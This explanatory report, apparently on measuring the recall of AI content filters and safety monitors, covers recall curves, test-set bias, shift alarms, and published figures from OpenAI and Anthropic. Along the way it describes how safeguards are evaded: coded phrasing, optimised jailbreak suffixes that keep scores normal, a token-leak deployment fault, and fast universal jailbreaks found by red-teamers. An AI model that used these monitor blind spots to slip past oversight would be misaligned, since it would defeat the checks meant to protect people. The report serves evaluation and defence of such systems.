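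Blocking can also distort the length axis. If the filter stops a conversation at turn 3, the log records a short conversation, while one it misses may continue for 20 turns. Recall would then appear to fall with length even if length had no effect on it. The developer can avoid this by measuring length only up to the point where the violation first appears.

Properties are also often correlated. If long conversations tend to be in one language, a curve for length partly reflects language. Physicists at CDF, a detector at Fermilab, had a trigger that depended on both missing energy and jets. According to *A Novel in situ Trigger Combination Method* (2012), they kept only events whose jets were well inside the plateau, so the curve depended only on missing energy. A developer could similarly plot length using only severe violations in English, if it has enough of them.

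### Building the curve

The developer starts with a random or weighted sample, has reviewers record the chosen property for every violation, and divides the violations into bins. It should choose the bins beforehand, because moving a boundary afterwards can hide where recall is low. It estimates recall in each bin by applying the earlier weighted formula to only that bin's violations.

Each bin needs its own interval. According to CERN's *Calculating trigger efficiencies*, the statistics guidelines at LHCb recommend the Wilson interval. For n equally weighted violations with an observed recall of r, it runs between

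[r + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the filter caught all ten violations in a bin, the interval is 72% to 100%. If it caught eight of the ten, the interval is 49% to 94%.

The standard formula assumes simple counts, each with an uncertainty equal to its square root. CERN's software uses a generalised version for counts that don't meet this assumption, such as those left after subtracting background, and weighted counts don't meet it either. A rough adjustment is to replace the sample size n with the effective sample size, which Pinterest calculates for its weighted samples. Suppose a bin has 20 flagged violations with a weight of 1 and two misses with a weight of 10. Estimated recall is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, and the effective sample size is about 7 rather than 22. Using this size widens the interval from 31–69% to 21–79%.

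This adjustment fails if reviewers find no misses in the bin. The 20 flagged violations all have a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 20 and the interval for recall is 84% to 100%. But reviewers read only a tenth of the unflagged conversations. By the rule of three, the bin could contain up to 30 misses, which would lower recall to 40%. The developer should use the wider range of 40% to 100%.

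If the property is a number, the developer can then fit a smooth curve through the bins. ATLAS fitted its muon trigger with a Fermi function, an S-shaped curve whose three parameters *Performance of the ATLAS muon trigger in pp collisions* (2014) describes as the plateau, the steepness of the rise and the threshold. One way to write it is

recall(x) = a ÷ (1 + e^(−b(x − c))),

where a is the plateau, b the steepness and c the midpoint. The CDF fit had a fourth parameter for the lowest efficiency. A filter may need one as well, because it could flag a fair share of even the mildest violations. The developer should not force the plateau to be 100%, since the fit would then hide exactly the misses that matter most.

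ATLAS also used its fit to find where the plateau begins, defined as the point where efficiency is 1% below the plateau value. Physicists can restrict an analysis to particles above that point, but a developer whose policy forbids mild violations can't leave them out.

The report should show a bin with no violations as empty, because a fitted curve passes smoothly through it and can make it look measured. Empty and nearly empty bins will be common. The earlier design with 15,000 reviews finds about 15 misses at the invented service, which is few to divide among even three severity bins. If misses have the same mix of severity at every score, about eight will be mild, six medium and one severe. About one sample in three would then contain no severe misses, and recall for severe cases would appear to be 100%.

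### What a plateau below 100% means

Random errors matter less the further a conversation is above the threshold. If recall levels off at 95%, the filter probably misses the remaining 5% for some other reason, and lowering the threshold a little may not help. The filter may work poorly in some languages, or its input may not have included the harmful part of the conversation.

Leong (2026) gives an accidental example in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, where the experimental software cut every text after 1,000 characters. For 200 of 300 long prompts, this removed all the harmful content before the text reached the classifiers, so they could not have detected it at any threshold. If a live filter had the same limit, its recall, plotted against the position of the harmful content, would drop sharply at 1,000 characters.

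In a layered system, the height of the plateau can help show which stage is causing the loss. In the three-level ATLAS muon trigger, the first level mostly determined the height of the plateau, while later levels made the rise sharper. An AI developer that found a low plateau could likewise start by checking the first stage of its system.

Splitting the curve by a second property may reveal the cause. The hypothetical filter misses 15 of 300 severe violations. Suppose 20 of the 300 are in one language, and the filter misses 12 of those. Its recall for severe violations is then 40% in that language and 99% across the other languages combined.

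Errors in the reference review can also cause a low plateau. If reviewers wrongly labelled 15 harmless unflagged conversations as severe violations, measured recall for severe cases would fall to 285 ÷ 315, or 90%. In the ATLAS tau study, real taus made up only a little over half of some samples, so the researchers had to subtract the background. A developer can correct such errors more easily by having experts reread the few severe misses.

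Once the developer knows where recall is low, it can change the threshold for those items only. *DECADE* (Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis, 2025) tests this in simulations of a trigger designed to select unusual events. The trigger's scores rose with momentum, so it mostly selected energetic events and missed gentler ones. Varying the threshold so that the same share of background events passed at every momentum greatly increased efficiency for gentler events and slightly reduced it for some energetic ones. A filter that is weak on short conversations could use a lower threshold for those, provided the second stage can handle the extra false alarms.

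### The average depends on the mix

Overall recall follows from the curve and the mix of violations:

recall = sum over bins of (recall in the bin × share of all violations in the bin).

The table applies this to the invented filter in three different months.

| | Recall | Usual month | Mostly severe | Mostly mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 65% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
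| Severe | 95% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Overall recall | | 80% | 89% | 71% |

The filter is the same in all three months, but its recall varies by 18 points. Comparisons between services can mislead for the same reason. A competitor's filter with recalls of 60%, 75% and 92% is worse at every level of severity. But if its traffic has the mostly severe mix, its overall recall is 85%, which looks better than the invented filter's usual 80%.

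The share of violations at each severity must include those the filter missed. Severe cases are 30% of all violations in the usual month but 36% of the flagged ones. The developer can correct for this in the same way as for the easy and hard violations in the tag-and-probe example. Suppose that, in a later month, the filter flags 455 mild, 160 medium and 95 severe violations. Dividing these counts by the recall at each severity (0.65, 0.80 and 0.95) gives totals of 700, 200 and 100, so overall recall is 710 ÷ 1,000, or 71%. As long as the curve hasn't changed, the developer can make this estimate without reviewing any unflagged conversations.

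### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first reporting spectrum bias, in 1978. They observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, for instance by disease severity. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) warn that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity where it is rarer.

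Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, illustrate this with a hypothetical tongue swab. It detects tuberculosis only if the airways contain enough bacteria, and people with more bacteria tend to have worse symptoms. Using estimates from real studies, they calculate that the swab would find 33% of all cases in the general population, 55% among people with a cough and 68% among people who seek care. They argue that a test's true characteristic is its threshold of detectability, and that sensitivity depends on both the threshold and the patients tested.

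Real tests behave similarly. A standard blood test for inflammation detected 91% of tuberculosis cases with many bacteria in the sputum but 47% of those with few. Software that reads chest X-rays detected 96% and 82%, respectively.

The hypothetical swab's measured recall also depends on the reference test. Among people seeking care, the swab finds 68% of the cases detectable by sputum culture, but 80% of those detectable by a less sensitive molecular test. The second figure is higher because the molecular test and the swab both miss many of the cases with few bacteria.

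Researchers can create spectrum bias by leaving out doubtful cases. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* demonstrates this by deliberately removing 241 people with intermediate antibody results from a random sample and keeping the 615 who were clearly positive or negative. A developer that drops every conversation on which reviewers disagree does much the same, and its filter will probably appear better than it is.

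### What has to stay the same

The reweighting above assumes that recall within each bin stays the same. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, examine such assumptions for a related task, estimating the prevalence of something from a classifier's scores. People first label a sample from a base period. The researchers use it to work out how scores and labels are related, then apply that relationship to later data without new labels. They can assume that either of two things has stayed the same:

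- With a stable calibration curve, items with a given score are violations as often as before.
- With stable class-conditional densities, violations have the same distribution of scores as before, and so do harmless items. Only prevalence changes.

Wu and Resnick relate the stability of class-conditional densities and calibration curves to the direction of causation. A disease causes symptoms, so if more people fall ill, each patient's symptoms should look much as before, and the class-conditional densities should stay stable. A comment is toxic because of how readers react to its words, which makes a stable calibration curve more plausible. The curve can still shift if two kinds of comment get the same score but differ in how often they are toxic, and one kind becomes more common.

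The assumptions lead to different estimates of recall. Suppose the number of conversations flagged by the invented filter doubles to 10,000, while the rest of the traffic looks the same. If the calibration curve is stable, 16% of the flagged conversations are still violations, so the filter catches 1,600 violations and misses 200, and recall is 89%. If the class-conditional densities are stable, recall is 80% by assumption. Harmless conversations still account for about 4,200 flags, so the other 5,800 must be violations, out of about 7,250 in total. Precision would then be 58% instead of 16%. Reviewing a few hundred flagged conversations would show which figure is closer, but not whether the number of misses had changed.

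In simulations with 20,000 items, Wu and Resnick found that the right assumption gave prevalence estimates within two percentage points of the true value, even with a weak classifier. With the wrong assumption, the estimates from a weak classifier were 24% when the true prevalence was 60%, and 98% when it was 33%. Estimates from a strong classifier were off by at most seven points.

They also used labels from August 2021 to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube each week in 2022. The choice of assumption affected the results much more than sampling error did, and towards the end of the year it determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic.

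In May 2022 the classifier, an outside service called Perspective API, changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. The researchers could rescore the comments they had already labelled and fit a new calibration curve. A developer that updates its filter can do the same with its stored sample. The old labels remain valid as long as the policy is unchanged and the developer hasn't used them for training.

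Rescoring old conversations doesn't help if users change their behaviour. Suppose people who make severe requests learn to phrase them in code, and recall for severe cases falls from 95% to 55%. With the usual mix, the filter now flags 195 mild, 320 medium and 165 severe violations, for an overall recall of 68%. A developer that still divides these counts by the old recalls would estimate that there were 300, 400 and 174 violations, and that overall recall was 680 ÷ 874, or 78%. It would conclude that severe requests had become rarer, when the filter was actually missing more of them. The flagged conversations look the same in both cases, so only new labels on unflagged ones can show which change happened. Wu and Resnick similarly suggest labelling a second sample from a later period to see which property was stable.

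### What a shift alarm can detect

New labels are expensive, so it would be useful to know when they are needed. Leong tested whether a change in a classifier's scores could serve as a warning. His monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set from earlier traffic. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = largest value of |F(recent) − F(reference)|,

where F is the share of scores at or below a given value, and raises an alarm if D is too large. He set the limit using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

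The experiment had 800 runs, covering four safety classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 repetitions. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 altered ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. A control stream contained no change. Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the change and the control raised no alarm, which happened in 694 runs, or 86.8%. No change went unnoticed. In the other 106 runs, the alarm came too early, the control also raised an alarm, or both. The control raised an alarm in 45 runs, or 5.6% of all runs. With the shorter window, valid alarms came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

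These figures provide little evidence about recall. The traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, and Leong stresses that the test measures whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. When he simulated smaller changes, altered prompts had to make up about 20% of traffic for the monitor to detect them 80% of the time. A method that accumulates small deviations needed only 4%, but it raised false alarms almost constantly in one test on varied traffic. At the invented service, recall would fall to 50% if misses rose from 200 to 800, but this would affect only six more conversations in 100,000.

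Successful evasion may also leave the scores looking normal. Leong collected 22 prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimised to fool one of the classifiers. That classifier gave nearly all of them scores close to those of harmless prompts, and its monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The test was imperfect because four of the prompts had lost their suffix when the software truncated them. Even so, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that recall hasn't fallen.

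An alarm doesn't mean that recall has fallen, either. Thousands of students asking about viruses before an exam could shift the scores without affecting any violation. When Leong replaced his uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code and creative writing, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative traffic reduced them to 2.6%.

More elaborate statistical methods may not help much. Leong found that a sequential betting test had no clear advantage when both methods had the same reference data. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues also found that a simple calibrated threshold was competitive with sequential tests, although their task was to detect unsafe outputs, not changes in traffic.

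### A permanent stream and fixed triggers

The safest approach is to review a small random sample of traffic continuously. At the hypothetical service, a simple random sample of 10,000 reviews a month would contain too few violations to track monthly changes in recall, but it would provide representative harmless traffic for setting alarm limits.

The monthly review stream is more useful if it is weighted toward high-scoring conversations. Using the division calculated earlier, reviewers would read 1,100 of the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations each month and 8,900 of the rest. They would normally find about three misses among the 1,100. The developer could decide in advance to run a full re-validation if reviewers found nine or more there. If the classifier's performance had not changed, this would happen in fewer than one month in 100. If misses in the high-scoring group quadrupled,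 recall would fall to 55%, and the rule would trigger a re-validation in about nine months out of ten.

Misses with low scores are harder to monitor. Reviewers would normally find one in only about 4% of months, so finding even one is reason to investigate. But if users found a way to get 1,000 additional violations past the filter with very low scores, recall would drop to 40%, and reviewers would still find none of those misses in about four months out of ten.

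The developer should therefore combine the stream with other triggers, and fix in advance what each one leads to.

| Trigger | What the developer can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New filter, model or threshold | Stored conversations and their labels | Run the new system on them and recalculate the curve |
| Different mix of flagged violations | The curve, if a check on unflagged traffic supports it | Reweight the bins |
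| New policy | Stored conversations, but not their labels | Have reviewers label them again |
| Alarm from the score monitor | Nothing until the cause is known | Review a sample of recent traffic |
| Report of a new way to evade the filter | Possibly the bins it doesn't affect | Draw and label a new sample |

A change of model can also change what users ask for, so rescoring stored conversations is only a first step. The average number of collisions per bunch crossing at ATLAS rose from 42 in 2022 to 51 in 2023, and ATLAS measured its tau trigger separately on each year's data. A developer could likewise repeat the full measurement after a set period, such as one year, even if no other event has prompted it.

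## Constructed test sets and the recall figures developers publish

The recall figures OpenAI has published for its monitors come from constructed test sets, which are collections of examples written, generated or selected for testing. Anthropic has also tested its classifiers on such sets. With a constructed set, the developer knows from the start which examples are violations, so it can easily find the ones the classifier missed. If the invented service put 600 prepared violations through its filter and the filter flagged 540, recall on that set would be 90%, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. Recall on its traffic would still be 80%, but the service could not learn that from the test.

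### Four sources of test cases

Synthetic examples are violations that people or language models write for the test. They show whether a filter recognises the behaviours its developer has thought of, including ones that no user has tried yet. OpenAI includes them in its test of the Astra monitor to cover behaviour it hasn't seen in production. Synthetic examples can't show how the filter handles requests that its developer didn't think of. If the same language model wrote both the training and the test examples, the filter may do well partly because it has learned that model's style.

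Red-team conversations come from people or programs that the developer asks to get past its safeguards. They show how much effort this takes, but they don't give recall on ordinary misuse, because red-teamers adjust their requests after every block and many of their attempts aren't violations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a random tenth of the queries from Anthropic's red-teaming programme and gave them to a model that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Only about 16% got a harmful answer, which the researchers thought was because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get around the filter. A developer that counted every such query as a violation would measure recall mostly on queries that weren't violations.

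Hard cases from production have the advantage that real users wrote them. They show where the filter is weak, but how weak it appears depends on how the developer found them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's own refusals of cybersecurity requests on prompts chosen partly because a classifier had flagged them and partly by grouping texts with similar meanings. A filter's own flags contain none of its misses, and grouping by meaning doesn't reliably find misses unlike anything the developer already knows about. OpenAI warns readers not to treat these sets as representative of production.

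The developer can also use test accounts to plant known violations in the live service and check whether the filter flags them. This tests the surrounding system as well as the classifier. It could, for instance, reveal a length limit like the one that cut off Leong's prompts. During Anthropic's red-teaming, one participant appeared to have defeated the safeguards completely. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a deployment fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the output. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

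Planted cases are most useful if the developer also runs the same examples through the filter offline. Suppose the invented service plants 200 violations, and the filter flags 170 of them live and 180 offline. The gap suggests a fault in the live system, perhaps an app version that bypasses the filter, no matter how unrealistic the examples are. Neither the live rate of 85% nor the offline rate of 90% is the recall on real violations, because the developer chose what to plant. Test accounts also lack the history of real accounts, which matters if the filter uses that history.

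Developers can also plant violations to check the reviewers, who see so few violations among unflagged conversations that the developer can hardly measure how many they overlook. If the developer mixes 100 planted violations into their queue and they recognise 70, it can roughly estimate that they overlook 30%, though planted violations may be easier to recognise than violations the classifier really missed. The developer has to exclude planted cases from its other estimates. At the invented service, including 200 of them would increase the number of violations by a fifth.

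### The test of OpenAI's GPT-5 monitor

For GPT-5, OpenAI reported results for both stages of its biology monitor. The first stage, which separates biology from other topics, had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The second stage, which picks out dangerous biology, had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI reused both results from the launch of an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, because the same models powered the monitor.

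For the second stage's test, OpenAI deliberately included successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The test also included difficult examples close to the boundary between high-risk and low-risk biology.

A test set built from known misses usually makes recall look lower than it is. Suppose the invented service improves its filter so that it catches 120 of the 200 violations it used to miss and still catches the other 800. Its recall is then 60% on the known misses but 92% on all 1,000 violations.

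Such a set is also misleading for comparing the two versions, because the old one scores 0% on it by definition. Suppose a replacement filter also catches 80% of violations, but its misses are independent of the old filter's. It would catch 160 of the 200 violations the old filter missed and miss 160 of the 800 it caught. Recall would still be 80%, but on the set of known misses it would appear to have risen from 0% to 80%.

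The precision figure is even harder to interpret without knowing what share of the test set were violations. If half were, a precision of 64.7% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the other examples. If only a tenth were, it would have wrongly flagged 5%. Multiplying the two stages' recalls gives 80%, but that isn't the recall of the whole system, because the first stage was meant to recognise biology in general and its misses could have been about any biology topic, from cell division to bird migration.

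### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI built the Astra monitor's test set partly from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases derived from production traffic. The set also includes synthetic examples and conversations from OpenAI's technical investigations team, which the company wants to be sure the monitor catches. OpenAI employees and experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the examples.

OpenAI describes the test set for GPT-5.6, the previous generation, in the same words, and reports the following recall for the two stages working together. The last column, which is not from OpenAI, shows what overall recall would be if the prompt and answer checks missed violations independently.

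| | Prompt | Answer | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall". Suppose it means that at least one of the two checks flagged the conversation, and that all three figures come from the same conversations. Then in cybersecurity, the check on prompts caught less than one percentage point of the 20.2% of violations that the check on answers missed. In biology, the check on prompts caught about half of what the check on answers missed. This suggests that a second look by the same kind of monitor adds little in cybersecurity, and a developer could use that result whatever the make-up of the test set.

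The figures are harder to use because OpenAI doesn't publish the number of examples or the share from each source. With 500 cybersecurity violations, the margin of error on 80.6% would be about ±3.5 points, and with 50 it would be ±11. The shares could matter more. If a monitor catches 70% of borderline production cases, 80% of investigators' cases and 98% of synthetic ones, its recall would be 83% on a test set with shares of 40%, 20% and 40%, and 93% on one with shares of 10%, 10% and 80%. The table also gives no precision or false-positive rate.

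Whether the test set can include violations the monitor missed depends on how investigators found the conversations. They may find a conversation through a tip-off or another account, in which case the monitor could have missed it, or they may start from the monitor's own flags. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the borderline production cases either. If its classifiers selected them, the set would contain few violations that those classifiers scored as harmless.

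The 83.8% recall for GPT-5 covers only the monitor's second stage, on a set partly made up of known misses, while the later 94.8% for biology covers both stages on a different mixture of examples. The 11-point difference therefore doesn't establish that the monitor improved. OpenAI also gives an "early" recall of 93.5% for its GPT-5.6 safeguards on key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting six new biological test tasks. This third kind of set depends on someone's judgment of which prompts were key.

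### SecureBio's outside test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards with its own test set, BioTIER. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation, were 66.2% and 99%.

The main advantage of this test is that the people who chose the requests hadn't built the filter. But it measures the whole system, not the monitor's recall. A request counts as refused if a safeguard blocks it, or if a panel of language models judges that the answer has no real substance. A request that the monitor misses can therefore still count as refused because the model's answer lacks substance. The 17.1% of requests that Astra didn't refuse also weren't all equally serious. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment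 of Sol that answers that aren't refusals can vary in how dangerous they are.

OpenAI's monitor for Sol caught 94.8% of biology violations on the company's own test set, yet the system refused only 66.2% of SecureBio's requests. SecureBio's requests may be harder to recognise. OpenAI's policy may also allow some requests that SecureBio wanted refused.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an assessment of that model's biological capabilities for which OpenAI had switched off its content filters. OpenAI doesn't state whether the filters were on when SecureBio obtained the 66.2%. If they were off, the filters would account for part of Astra's apparent 17-point gain, and the comparison with 94.8% would be meaningless. The share of harmless requests the system didn't answer also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, so some of the gain may come from greater caution in general.

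### How Anthropic made its test data

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's classifiers largely on synthetic data. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate requests and answers for each kind. They multiplied the examples by rewording and disguising them.

For the automated test, they combined known and new jailbreak methods with ten questions related to chemical weapons. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a model with no refusal training, so that failed attempts would not count as violations. To limit overlap with the training data, they set aside 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. Language models graded the answers.

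Like SecureBio's figure, the 95% includes attempts the model would have refused without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%, so they stopped an estimated 94% or more of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

The 5,681 attempts also share ten questions, so the effective sample is smaller than that count. If the attempts were all independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.6 points. In the human red-teaming, however, some questions were much harder to get answered than others, with four successful reports for the hardest and over 30 for the easiest. A correlation of just 0.05 between attempts at the same question would make the 5,681 equivalent to about 190 independent attempts and widen the margin to about ±3 points. More attempts at the same ten questions would hardly narrow it.

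The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible in their dataset while keeping false alarms on other data below fixed limits. They describe the 5,681 attempts as a subset of that dataset, so they may have tuned the thresholds partly on their test examples. This would inflate the result, but only slightly, because two thresholds can't adapt very closely to thousands of examples.

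The better-known result from the same paper comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a method that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, a rate too high for practical use. The more practical classifiers never went through that red-teaming, and their robustness figures come from automated tests and replayed prompts.

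For the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on about 7,000 red-team exchanges seeking information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All came from red-teamers who had contributed nothing to the training data. This separates test data from training data more strictly than holding out individual exchanges, since one person's attempts tend to be alike.

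Two choices may still have inflated the results. When the researchers combined two classifiers, they picked the weights that worked best on the test set, although equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. They also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even if most of the harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attackers' success.

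### What a flag rate shows

Both papers also report how much live traffic the classifiers flag. Sharma and colleagues ran their improved system on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

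Where violations are rare, the flag rate gives a useful ceiling on the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate can be lower because some of the flagged items may be violations. The invented service's flag rate is also 0.05%, and its false-positive rate is 0.042%.

A flag rate gives almost no information about recall. A filter that flagged 5,000 of the invented service's conversations at random would also have a flag rate of 0.05%, but it would catch only about one in every 2,000 violations. A low flag rate rules out high recall only when violations are much more common than flags. For example, if 0.2% of conversations were violations, a filter that flagged 0.05% of conversations could catch at most a quarter of the violations.

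The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also exaggerates the improvement. The first figure is an increase in refused conversations, while the second is a share of queries, and the two systems had different constitutions and protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues give a more comparable figure, much lower than 0.38%, for a system of the older design. The table shows these rates alongside the red-teaming results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

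| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier that sees prompt and answer | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

In this comparison, the flag rate fell by about a third, and the final system flags more than the two before it. Its advantage over those two is mainly its lower cost.

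The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, at 0.005 per thousand queries compared with 0.019 for the older design, but this figure is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the final system were no better than the older design, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The rate also depends on who does the testing. Expert red-teamers from outside the bounty programme, with considerable effort and automated tools, found methods that worked on all the questions against the two-stage version.

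### The case for constructed sets

Supporters of constructed sets can argue that the most serious violations may be missing from any random sample a developer could afford to review. Suppose five of the invented service's 10,000,000 conversations ask for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. A random sample of 1,000,000 would contain none of them about 59% of the time. Even if reviewers found all five and the filter had flagged every one, the 95% interval for recall would extend down to 57%. For a more precise estimate, the developer has to write examples or have experts write them.

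This is a good reason to build such a set, but the result doesn't measure recall on real traffic. The examples show how experts think a dangerous person would ask. If the real requests are vaguer, or spread over several weeks, the filter could catch every example and still miss all five. Including conversations from real investigations partly protects against this, as long as the investigators found them without the filter.

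Another reason not to rely on average recall is that it can hide a determined adversary's success. If one person finds a wording that the hypothetical filter can't recognise and sends ten requests, the filter catches none of them, but its overall recall falls only from 80% to 79%. The developer's monthly figure would look normal.

A fixed test set doesn't measure the worst case either, because the adversary isn't limited to what is in it. In OpenAI's automated search for attacks on GPT-5.6, the best attack initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI made further changes, it succeeded on none, but that result applies to one known attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found methods that worked across many forbidden cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing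 to find similar ones. UK AISI had much more information about the safeguards than an outsider would, so its results probably understate how long a real attacker would need.

OpenAI likewise reports that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked all the verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. UK AISI had separately found a general jailbreak method in six hours, but a configuration problem then kept it from checking whether OpenAI's later changes worked. A developer that fixes every failure and repeats the same test will approach 100% on that set, regardless of how many other attacks still succeed. Measuring worst-case performance requires new attackers each time, and the natural result to report is how long they took to succeed.

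### The case against them

The most obvious objection is that the developer chooses the mix of severities in the test set. The 90% recall at the start of this section could come from a set with 460 severe violations, 80 medium and 60 mild. The invented filter catches 95%, 80% and 65% of these respectively, or 540 of 600. But only 30% of the violations in the filter's traffic are severe.

If the developer reports recall separately for each group, readers who know the mix of groups in real traffic can reweight the results to address this objection. But this works only if the constructed examples in each group are as hard to catch as the real ones. Reweighting won't correct for severe examples that are unusually blatant.

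Test examples may also resemble the training data. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers did worse at classifying prompts from held-out attacks than from familiar ones, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Holding out attack methods or red-teamers reduces the problem. For Astra, OpenAI held out one of the programs that generate jailbreaks and used it for half of the prompts in a fixed test of the model's own refusals. Reporting results for the two halves of such a test separately would show roughly how much familiarity helps, but the held-out half would still reflect what the developer already thinks an attack looks like.

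Including known failures in a test set lowers measured recall, as probably happened with the GPT-5 set, so critics can't assume that every published figure overstates recall. A set that combines past misses with synthetic examples is biased in both directions. Unless the developer reports results for the two groups separately, nobody outside the company can tell which bias is larger or safely assume that they cancel out.

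### What a developer would have to disclose

For readers to treat a published figure as recall on real traffic, the developer would need to disclose at least the following:

- How each violation entered the set. For cases from production, this means the chance of selection for flagged and unflagged conversations alike.
- The number of violations and the recall for each source and each type of harm, with an estimate of how common each type is among all violations in traffic, including those the filter missed.
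- Who labelled the examples, under which version of the policy, and whether they could see the filter's verdict.
- Which examples, authors or generating models also contributed to training or to the choice of thresholds.
- What counts as caught, and whether the model's own refusals are included.
- The flag rate on live traffic for the same version and threshold, and which products or customers the test leaves out.

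The examples in a purely synthetic set were never in the traffic, so they have no chance of selection for the developer to disclose. The developer can use recall on such a set to estimate recall on traffic only by weighting the results by violation type, and only after checking some real violations of each type to see whether the filter catches them at a rate similar to that for the synthetic ones. Otherwise, the developer should call the figure recall on a constructed set.

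OpenAI already publishes some figures that it ties to real use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without any other safeguard. The remaining share, about one output in 2,100, measures the prevalence of violations rather than recall, and much of it could be false alarms even if the grader's false-alarm rate is small. But if reviewers confirmed the violations in such a sample and OpenAI recorded which of them its monitor flagged, it could calculate the monitor's recall on the same conversations.
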